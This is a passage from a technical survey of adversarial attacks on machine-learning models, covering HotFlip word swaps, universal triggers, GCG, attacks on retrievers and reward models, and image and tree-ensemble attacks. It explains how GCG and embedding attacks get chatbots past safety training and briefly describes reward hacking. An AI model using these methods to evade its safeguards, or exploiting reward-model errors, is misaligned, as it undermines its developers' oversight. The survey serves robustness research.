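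elShehaby and Matrawy find a catch in each. Random padding can make malicious traffic easier to detect, and its effect varies between models. Response times depend on many things besides the detector, and watching them for long enough to learn anything increases the risk of discovery. The surrogate attack assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

The last objection is the strongest, since an outsider is unlikely to obtain that much labelled traffic. The other two show that the attacks are unreliable, but they can still be worthwhile for an intruder who controls many infected machines and can tolerate losing some. elShehaby and Matrawy concede that all three attacks could be very damaging.

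They also write, citing an earlier survey, that existing packet-level attacks generally come without any evaluation of whether the altered traffic remains malicious. They undercut this claim when they summarize the three newer attacks, crediting each with preserving both the malicious function and the connection. How thoroughly each study tested this matters because a detector that misses a botnet's altered traffic has failed only if the botnet still works.

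## Choosing word replacements by gradient in text classifiers

Text classifiers sort news articles by topic, label reviews as positive or negative, and filter messages. Because a small step from one word's embedding almost never reaches another word's, attacks on these models mostly use the gradient to choose among existing words. The new words also have to preserve the text's meaning, but human judges have often found that they do not.

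### Why a gradient step rarely reaches a word

Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers (real models use hundreds). In the review "this was a good movie", the embedding of "good" is (0.2, 0.4), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (0.8, −0.5). Adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (0.28, 0.35), which should raise the loss by about 0.09. No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good", so choosing the nearest word leaves the review and its loss unchanged. Repeating the step from "good" gives the same result.

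A longer step can reach a different word, but that word may be some distance from the point the gradient indicated. This is hardly a problem for images, because rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels moves it at most half a level. A real model's words are thousands of points in a space with a hundred or more dimensions, and almost all of that space is far from any word.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this difficulty when they adapted their image attacks to text. Their target was an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers (its embedding). To replace a word, they used only the signs of the gradient, as FGSM does. They searched the dictionary for the word where the signs of the difference between its embedding and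 the current word's best matched the signs of the gradient. They repeated this with other words in the review until the label changed.

The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words out of about 71 in each. The model classified all of those reviews correctly before the attack, but only 78% of reviews it had not seen, and Papernot and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeded on unseen reviews. In one example, the attack replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent", and the model changed its answer to positive. A reader would still take the sentence as a complaint, so the model's answer is wrong. However, the new sentence is ungrammatical, a problem the researchers left to future work.

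Comparing only signs also ignores how far each replacement moves the numbers. In the two-number example, the attacker wants the first number to rise and the second to fall. Replacing "good" with either "fine", at (0.5, 0.3), or "bad", at (0.9, −0.2), does both. Comparing signs cannot distinguish these replacements, although "bad" moves much further in the harmful direction.

### The HotFlip estimate

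Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. Write $e_a$ for the embedding of the current word $a$, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss at that point. If the loss were a straight-line function of the embedding, then changing the word to $b$ would give

$$L(e_b) \approx L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)\cdot g,$$

so the estimated gain from the swap is

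$$s(a \to b) = (e_b - e_a)\cdot g.$$

For "fine", the difference from "good" is (0.3, −0.1), and the estimated gain is $0.3 \times 0.8 + (-0.1)\times(-0.5) = 0.29$. The table gives the same calculation for two other words. Its last column is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Estimated gain | Cosine similarity to "good" |
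|---|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, −0.3) | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| fine | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| bad | (0.9, −0.2) | (0.7, −0.6) | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate using one-hot vectors. A word's one-hot vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word itself and 0 everywhere else. Swapping $a$ for $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated gain is the gradient's entry for $b$ minus its entry for $a$. The model converts a one-hot vector to an embedding by looking it up in a table, so both forms give the same number.

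Using the gradient is faster than testing every replacement. A 71-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary allow about 710,000 single-word swaps, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one run and one gradient computation. After each swap, the attacker computes a new gradient because the text has changed. A beam search keeps several partly edited versions at every stage, because the best first swap may not be part of the best pair.

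"Bad" has the highest estimate, but "this was a bad movie" is a negative review, so a model that labels it negative is correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and were the same part of speech. They also did not replace common function words or swap a word for another form of itself. In the example, the similarity rule excludes "bad" and leaves "fine" as the best choice.

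Under these rules, swapping one or two words produced only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had classified correctly. In one, a negative review calls "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive.

HotFlip did far better at changing single characters, its main purpose. It attacked a model that reads individual letters and sorts articles from AG News, a standard dataset, into four topics. After "mood" was changed to "mooP", the model moved an article about Soweto's centenary from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. When the attack could edit up to 10% of an article's characters, the model misclassified more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Readers correct typos almost automatically,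 but the model builds its representation of a word from the letters. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words in that representation were "moral" and "coral".

### Testing the shortlist on the real model

HotFlip's straight-line estimate is good only near the current word. The largest term it leaves out is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d, \qquad d = e_b - e_a,$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. This term grows with the square of the distance. The jump from "good" to "bad" is about 2.9 times as long as the jump to "fine", so if the loss curves equally in both directions, the error is 8.5 times as large. Since real words are far apart, almost every swap is a long jump by this standard.

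Because the estimate can be wrong, attackers use it only to make a shortlist. They might take the 20 words with the highest estimates, run the model on each resulting sentence, and keep the sentence with the highest actual loss. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that testing more candidates this way greatly improved their results. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, test 256 candidates at every step. Greedy coordinate gradient, a well-known attack on chatbots, also uses the estimate to choose candidates and then tests them on the model.

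Wallace and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of taking a small gradient step and moving to the nearest word, and found that it converged more slowly. A little algebra suggests why. After a step of $\alpha g$, the squared distance to the embedding of $b$ is $\|d\|^2 - 2\alpha\, d\cdot g + \alpha^2\|g\|^2$. The last term is the same for every word, so the nearest word is the one with the highest value of

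$$d\cdot g - \frac{\|d\|^2}{2\alpha}.$$

This is HotFlip's estimate minus a penalty for distance. The current word scores 0, and when $\alpha$ is small, the penalty makes every other word score below 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, "fine" scores $0.29 - 0.5 = -0.21$, so the search stays at "good". It moves to "fine" only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.17. Some penalty is sensible because the estimate is least reliable for distant words, but running the model on the candidates tests them directly.

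### Attacking the embeddings themselves

The attacker can also keep the altered embedding without mapping it back to a word. PGD then works as it does on images, within a ball of radius ε around each original embedding. Tamber and colleagues use a one-step version to train models.

The result is a list of numbers that can't be entered as text, so it doesn't show that an outsider could fool the model. It is more useful as a bound, because if no point in the ball fools the model, then replacing words with others inside the ball can't fool it either. The same relationship holds between features and packets in network traffic. But a model that fails somewhere in the ball may still withstand every word replacement inside it. In the example, the ball needs a radius of 0.32 to reach "fine", and a model could fail at thousands of points inside it that correspond to no word.

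Resistance to perturbed embeddings carries over only partly to character swaps. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character model against perturbed embeddings, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.2% to 87.4%. Training against character swaps lowered it to 69.3%, but this comparison favours the swaps because the test attack also swapped characters.

### Optimising probabilities instead of words

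Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found another way to use small gradient steps. Their attack assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text. Probabilities can change a little at a time, even though words cannot. For a given set of probabilities $\pi$, the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

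$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j\, e_j.$$

With 70% on "good" and 30% on "fine", this is (0.29, 0.37).

The danger is that an average of two words might fool the model when neither word does so alone. To reduce it, Guo and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise $u_j$ to each token's score $\theta_j$ before converting the scores to weights:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + u_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\theta_v + u_v)/T\big)}.$$

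When the temperature $T$ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the noise determines which one. The model's input is therefore usually close to real text, but gradients can still be computed for the scores $\theta_j$.

The attack minimises a sum of three terms. The first is Carlini and Wagner's penalty on the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong one. The second penalises text that is improbable under a language model, which discourages nonsense. The third measures how far the text has drifted from the original. After 100 gradient steps, the attacker draws complete texts from the final probabilities and stops when one fools the model, or after 100 attempts. The attacker has to test complete texts because the gradient steps use weighted averages of words, and an average that fools the model may yield words that don't.

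Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts for each task. On AG News, it reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model commonly adapted for classification, from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, which queries the model without using gradients, reduced accuracy only to 10.6% and changed the texts more, according to an automatic similarity score. Guo and colleagues' attack took about 20 seconds per text and can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

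Unlike pixels, the tokens an attacker optimises can change when the text is typed out and the model splits it again. For example, the attack can choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", but the model would split the typed word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the published accuracies account for it.

Without the language-model term, the attack filled articles with fragments such as "accessrage". Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, where they used gradients to make texts harder to translate. Without a fluency constraint, their search found texts that were hard only because they made no sense.

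Word replacements can change a text's meaning even when the result is fluent. Guo and colleagues say their changes preserve most of the original meaning, but some of their examples are doubtful. In one, the model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence says that pesticides should not exceed certain official limits. The second says that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum, and the attack changed "no" to "varying". The model switched from contradiction to entailment, which is a reasonable answer for the new sentence. In another example, the attack turned an article about the market for personal computers into one about an index of "personal consumers". The model's label changed from science to business, and many people would agree with the new label.

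### One phrase for many inputs

The attacks so far produce a new edit for each text. Wallace and colleagues looked for a universal trigger, a short phrase that causes the same error when an attacker adds it to almost any input. For a trigger $p$ and a target class $t$, the problem is

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(p;\,x),\, t)\big],$$

where $p;\,x$ is the trigger followed by the text. A universal trigger is the text counterpart of the printed patch for images.

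The search starts with a filler phrase such as "the the the" in front of a batch of reviews. It averages the gradient over the batch, uses the HotFlip estimate to shortlist replacements for each trigger word, and keeps those that lower the actual loss most. It then repeats this on the next batch. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment, because changing the prediction by putting "awful" in front of a positive review would prove little.

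The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. For negative reviews, the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

Triggers can expose patterns that a model has learned from its data. On the two-sentence task, adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.4% of the entailed pairs as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues found that "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the model had learned to rely on that word alone. Part of the effect could be legitimate, since a sentence that starts with "nobody" can look like a denial. But adding "championship", which doesn't deny anything, also reduced accuracy on entailed pairs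 to below 1%, on two models used in the search and on a third that was not.

A person would immediately notice a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes", and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) adds that simple automatic rules could catch such phrases. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes successful triggers that also look natural to people.

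### Does the altered text still mean the same?

Most attacks that replace words claim to preserve meaning, and most check this automatically. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people to judge this instead. They re-tested two published attacks that swap words for synonyms without using gradients. TextFooler replaces words one at a time, starting with those that most affect the model's prediction. The other attack uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of altered texts. The paper that introduced it, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), had reported that people found the altered texts similar to the originals and still classified them correctly.

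Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved a sentence's meaning, rather than whether the two versions were similar, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a model could reasonably label negative.

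A grammar checker also found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mix of real and altered sentences told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. A replacement word needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, up from 0.5 in TextFooler. The original and altered sentences needed a similarity of at least 0.98, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one list of numbers. A swap also could not introduce a grammatical error. They applied these limits during the search instead of filtering its results afterward. They attacked BERT models trained separately for each dataset.

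| Dataset | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
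| MNLI (sentence pairs) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, though the Yelp texts still fell slightly short of the pass mark. The limit on individual words mattered most. Removing it raised success back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference. In the earlier example, raising the similarity limit from 0.8 to 0.9 rules out "fine", at 0.84, and leaves only "decent", which reduces the estimated gain from 0.29 to 0.07.

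Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to existing synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. They partly tested whether a weak search could explain the low success rates instead. Under the stricter limits, the genetic search used over 160 times as many queries on the MR sentences but raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%. But neither search used gradients or could rephrase a sentence. The limits also reject some harmless edits, since a good paraphrase can share few words with the original. The low success rates therefore apply to close synonyms, and a model that withstands those may still fail on a reworded sentence.

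Preserving meaning is also a stricter test than some purposes require. In a test of a topic classifier, an edit is fair as long as the correct topic stays the same, even if the article now describes talks with a different country. Somebody spreading a false story needs edits that keep the story itself the same. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) examined the label as well as the language, and its findings were similar to those of Morris and colleagues. Most attacks fooled the classifier but often did not properly preserve the original label.

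The problem persists in recent work. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that one team's attack on misinformation classifiers did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that 7% of the altered texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The team blamed the language model it used to choose replacements by filling in blanks. Such a model proposes words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The team also suspected that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. The sample was probably harder than usual, because 96% of it targeted a classifier already trained to resist attacks, which may take larger edits to fool.

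Automatic scores can miss such changes because they average over a text. Guo and colleagues measure similarity with BERTScore, which matches each original token to the closest token in the altered text and takes a weighted average of the similarities. Changing one word in a long text barely affects the average, even if the meaning depends on that word. Inserting "not" leaves every original word with a near-perfect match. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, calls most of its edits semantically faithful, partly because the edits made with TextFooler scored above 0.98 on BERTScore. That score is weak evidence of faithfulness, given how people rated TextFooler's edits in 2020.

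Many researchers still rely on scores of this kind. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) measures meaning by the similarity of sentence encodings. *destroR* (2025), which attacks classifiers of Bengali text, acknowledges that its similarity score can be too high for short texts and that no human has checked the results. *LBA* (2026) adds a more direct test by asking GPT-4o, a large language model, to classify each altered text and counting how often its answer matches the original label. For a classifier, what matters is whether the original label is still correct, but GPT-4o can also misread an altered text.

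## Attacks on models that generate or score text

A classifier outputs one label from a short list, so an attack succeeds when the label changes. A chatbot or translation system generates a passage, which can go wrong in many ways. A search engine's ranking model returns a score that matters only in comparison with other scores. An attacker who wants to use gradients against these models first has to express the desired outcome as a single number to raise or lower.

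### The probability of a chosen passage

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The attacker chooses a target passage $t_1, \dots, t_H$ and looks for an input $x$ that makes it likely. The probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the loss to minimise is

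$$L(x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log P(t_h \mid x,\, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1}).$$

Suppose a tester wants to know whether small edits to a bad film review can make a summariser open with "A wonderful film". If the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the phrase has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.6.

Each probability in the sum assumes that the model has already written the earlier target tokens, which it might never do. A lower loss can therefore go with a worse result for the attacker, as two invented edits show:

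| | "A" | "wonderful" | "film" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Edit 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.62 |

If the model always writes its most probable token, edit 2 produces the target phrase, because each token in the phrase has a probability above 0.5. Under edit 1, some other first token could have a probability of 0.5, and the summary would then start with that token, even though edit 1 has the lower loss.

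Even if the phrase appears, the summary might continue "is what the trailer promised", so somebody has to read what the model writes. When the target is an exact text, a program can check for a match instead. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), for example, looks for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text word for word, to test whether the model has memorised it.

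Most goals are looser, and researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that their good results on ordinary text did not carry over to the distorted text that attacks can produce. The judges' reliability also depended on which model had written the text. A published success rate therefore partly reflects the judge's mistakes.

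### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) in 2023 to minimise this loss by changing tokens. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) traces GCG to HotFlip through *AutoPrompt* (2020), which had a harmless purpose. AutoPrompt looks for a few extra tokens that turn a task such as labelling film reviews into filling in a blank, which a language model can already do.

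In each GCG step, the attacker computes one gradient and uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for every editable position. There are usually too many to test them all, so the attacker runs the model on a random batch of single-token swaps from these shortlists and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Unlike AutoPrompt, which tests replacements for one position at a time, GCG compares swaps at different positions.

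Testing the candidates takes most of the computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) estimates that one run of a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations. If a step tests 128 candidates and the backward pass for the gradient takes as much computation as three runs, the step takes the equivalent of 131 runs, about 2% of which is the backward pass. Each step changes a single token, and a search of 100 steps would need about 13,000 runs, not counting the computation needed to generate and judge an answer.

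### Making text harder to translate

Kalikman and colleagues used a search of this kind to build harder tests for translation systems, because the best systems now score almost the same on standard ones. They lowered the score from Sentinel rather than choosing a target translation. Sentinel is a model that reads only the source text and predicts how well systems will translate it.

With this objective, a word-replacement attack does not have to preserve the meaning of the original text. Every new text has its own correct translation, so a bad translation counts as a failure of the model as long as the new text makes sense.

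To keep the texts sensible, Kalikman and colleagues added a grammar classifier's loss to the objective. They also developed two versions of the method. ATO-Direct swaps only whole words, then picks the text with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. ATO-TwoPhase first allows pieces of words, which produces gibberish that Sentinel rates as very hard. A second search then minimises perplexity alone to turn the gibberish into readable sentences.

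Three systems translated 200 texts into five languages. Kalikman and colleagues scored the translations with two automatic measures other than Sentinel, because the search might have exploited Sentinel's errors. One of them, xCOMET, gives a perfect translation a score of 1. People also rated 25 of the texts and their translations from 1 to 5.

| Text | Sentinel | xCOMET | Perplexity | Grammar (people) | Plausibility (people) | Translation (people) |
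|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.93 | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.88 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 0.18 | 0.86 | 119.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.02 | 0.86 | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.00 | 0.82 | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The Sentinel score fell to zero, but the translations got only moderately worse. Human ratings of the translations, which covered only the weakest of the three systems, fell by at most 0.4, with a margin of error of about 0.3 on each average. Perplexity was just as poor a measure once a search had optimised it. By that measure, the ATO-TwoPhase texts were as fluent as the originals, but people found them the least grammatical of all.

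Kalikman and colleagues also tried replacing two words at random. Over the same systems and languages, their published xCOMET scores for random common words average about 0.75, lower than for either gradient method. Random swaps probably produce a lot of nonsense, which a system can hardly translate well, so a lower score alone does not show that a text is a fair test. The gradient search is worthwhile only if its texts are more natural than random ones, but the human raters did not see the random ones.

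### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Tamber and colleagues attack models that output only a score, so they don't need a judge to evaluate free text. They treat three kinds of scoring model as one family. A dense retriever turns a query and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by cosine similarity to the query. A reranker takes the query with each top-ranked passage and scores the passage again. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot.

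In each case the attacker edits a text to raise its score. For a query $q$, an irrelevant passage $x'$ succeeds if it beats every other passage $z$ in the collection $C$:

$$s(q, x') > \max_{z \in C} s(q, z).$$

For a reward model, an answer that people rejected has to outscore the one they preferred.

The targets were a BERT-based retriever that searched 8.8 million passages, a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker that sorted 100 passages per query, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Three attacks make small edits. The simplest introduces typos and moves, repeats or deletes words. Another uses HotFlip swaps, and the third takes its replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. All three use the target's scores to choose between candidates, but only HotFlip needs the target's parameters.

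Two further attacks insert text. Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises at all. Query injection copies the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

The table gives success rates before and after adversarial training on a mixture of attacks. For the editing attacks, the number in brackets is the average number of edits, counting a failed attack as 512 edits.

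| Model | Typos and word moves | HotFlip | Blank-filling | Sentence injection | Query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, before | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Retriever, after | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Reranker, before | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Reranker, after | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% | 0.03% |
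| Reward model, before | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.3% | – |
| Reward model, after | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | – |

After training, most of the editing attacks still worked when allowed enough edits, but they needed more edits than before. Tamber and colleagues deliberately allowed that many. When they gave the typo attack a smaller search, training appeared to help much more than it did under the full search.

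Access to gradients helped most against the retriever, where HotFlip needed about half as many edits as blank-filling. Against the reward model, blank-filling needed fewer. Tamber and colleagues conclude that research has focused too much on gradient-guided swaps. However, an attack's success is clear-cut only if the edited text remains as irrelevant, or as bad, as the original. Blank-filling tends to produce readable text, so some of its edits may have improved a rejected answer. Similarly, an irrelevant passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine only after blank-filling had packed it with garbled claims about coffee.

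Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. Training the reranker only on inserted text cut successful sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.2%, but HotFlip then needed fewer edits, 52 instead of 62. Training on HotFlip swaps or on perturbed embeddings did not reliably help against inserted text. Training on a mixture of these attacks gave the broadest protection and had little effect on ordinary performance, which rose slightly on average for the retriever and reranker and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. Larger models were not consistently safer. Of three other reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

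A reward model's errors can cause problems even without an attacker. Training rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers, so it can drift towards answers that exploit those errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and others with adversarially trained ones. A language model acting as judge preferred the chatbots trained with the adversarially trained reward models in about 46% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 39–43%, with the rest ties. The differences were statistically significant but small.

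### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, try to make attacks cheaper by not computing the gradient at all. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers $h$, its hidden state. They fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the hidden state of a middle layer:

$$\hat g = A h + b.$$

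For an attack on embeddings, the attacker then runs only the first part of the model and skips the backward pass. The formula has to be fitted separately for each model and objective.

They tested this on three open models, using public benchmarks that measure how often an attack gets a chatbot past its safety training. The attacks sometimes succeeded, and the table gives their success rates on the larger benchmark.

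| Attack | Gradient | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on embeddings | Exact | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM on embeddings | Predicted | 6.8% | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| Ten-step PGD on embeddings | Exact | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |
| Ten-step PGD on embeddings | Predicted | 3.9% | 18.7% | 15.4% |
| GCG on tokens | Exact | 5.0% | 49.4% | 17.2% |
| GCG on tokens | Predicted | 4.4% | 50.9% | 19.4% |

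The headline 532% increase in throughput is the rise in successful FGSM attacks on Qwen3-4B from 0.65 to 4.11 per second. The attack produced about 12 times as many altered inputs per second, but the share that worked fell by about half.

In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, only 61% of the predicted gradient entries had the right sign, compared with 50% for guessing. On a linear model, if the errors were equally common among large and small entries, FGSM with those signs would have 22% of its full effect (0.61 − 0.39). Ciosek and colleagues suspect that such errors build up over many steps, which would explain why PGD suffered most. On the smaller benchmark, FGSM with predicted gradients never succeeded against two of the three models.

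Bad predictions harm GCG much less, because it still uses the exact loss to choose which swap to keep. The prediction only has to get some useful swaps onto the shortlists. Success rates barely changed, and the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. It is less clear how much the prediction contributed. Ciosek and colleagues compared it with random tokens that they had not tested on the model, and those tokens did much worse. A search that used the exact loss to test swaps from random shortlists would have been a more informative comparison.

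The speed-up is also larger than the operation count in *Risk Under Pressure* suggests. If the backward pass were 2% of the work, removing it would save almost no time, but a threefold speed-up means that computing the gradient took about two-thirds of the time. Running time need not follow the number of operations, because hardware can process many candidates in parallel, and the two studies may have tested different numbers of candidates. The saving probably depends heavily on the software and hardware.

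Fitting the formula also takes time, between 159 and 260 seconds for one embedding attack. At that rate, gradient prediction saves time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked inputs, and even the larger benchmark has only 320 test prompts. The method therefore suits developers who need adversarial examples in bulk, for instance for training, while somebody testing a single model would learn more from ten exact PGD steps.

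### Embeddings that nobody can type

In the same experiments, exact PGD on embeddings succeeded more often than GCG on every model. The comparison is rough because the attacks change different parts of the input. It probably understates the gap, because the GCG tests included prompts on which the model failed without an attack, while the embedding tests excluded them.

A token search can miss a weakness because its shortlists of candidate tokens were poor or it ran out of steps. An embedding attack does not have to produce real tokens, so withstanding a strong one is better evidence that a model is robust to small changes than withstanding a token search that uses similar compute.

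A failure is weaker evidence of what ordinary users could make the model do, because they cannot type the altered embeddings. The threat is real for a model with public parameters, since anyone running it can input any embeddings, but they could also retrain the model.

Passing a robustness test also has limits, because a small region around one prompt excludes nearly everything else a user might type, such as an extra sentence. When Tamber and colleagues trained their retriever only against perturbed embeddings, the number of HotFlip edits needed for a successful attack rose only from 16.2 to 17.4, and sentence injection still worked 28.2% of the time.

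### Images as input

Many chatbots now use vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector maps them into the language model's input space, and the language model processes them alongside the text. All of these steps are differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the probability of a chosen passage changes with each pixel and apply PGD, as with an image classifier. To make a model describe a cat as a dog, for example, the attacker would alter the cat picture to raise the summed log-probability of the tokens in "a photo of a dog".

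Image input lets the attacker work in small steps again, and the result is an ordinary image file that a user can upload. The attacker can change the numbers that reach the language model almost continuously, but only to values that the encoder can produce from an image.

Small changes to an image can severely degrade a vision-language model's performance. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the open model LLaVA failed almost completely when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports steep drops in captioning and question answering performance with changes of up to 4 levels.

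Replacing LLaVA's image encoder with one trained on adversarial images restored much of its performance, which suggests that the encoder is the weak point. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) argues that robustness is not mainly a property of the encoder, because an adversarial change to the image must also survive the connector and the language model before it alters the answer. The two findings are compatible, because an encoder that filters out the change protects everything after it, even though a change that gets through does not always produce a wrong answer. A test that measures only how far the encoder's output moves can therefore overstate the danger, so the tester also has to check what the model writes.

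## Attacking models whose gradients are missing or unknown

White-box attacks need the target model's gradient, which an attacker can lack for two reasons. An outsider usually cannot see the model's parameters and so cannot compute its gradient. Other models, including the decision trees common in intrusion detection, have no useful gradient. In both cases, attackers usually attack a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the target. They can also attack trees directly, without gradients.

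### A tree with one split

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed score. Suppose a detector has a single split, on a packet rate $z$ scaled from 0 to 1:

$$T(z) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } z < 0.5,\\ +1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A positive score means "attack". A flood with $z = 0.55$ scores +1, as it would at 0.54 or 0.56, so the gradient is zero. It is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the score jumps and has no gradient. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so it returns the flood unchanged however large ε is. Yet lowering the rate by just over 0.05 would evade the detector. PGD would also return the flood unchanged without its random start. With ε = 0.1, the start falls between 0.45 and 0.65 and has a 25% chance of landing below the threshold.

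Real detectors combine many trees. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes the two main designs, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. A boosted model adds up the leaf values and converts the sum to a probability. The sum of many flat functions is still flat between thresholds, so the gradient remains zero. (Gradient boosting does use gradients in training, but with respect to the model's output, not its input.)

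*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that this lack of smoothness might make trees seem more robust than neural networks. An attack that needs no gradients fooled boosted models of 200 trees with barely visible changes to images.

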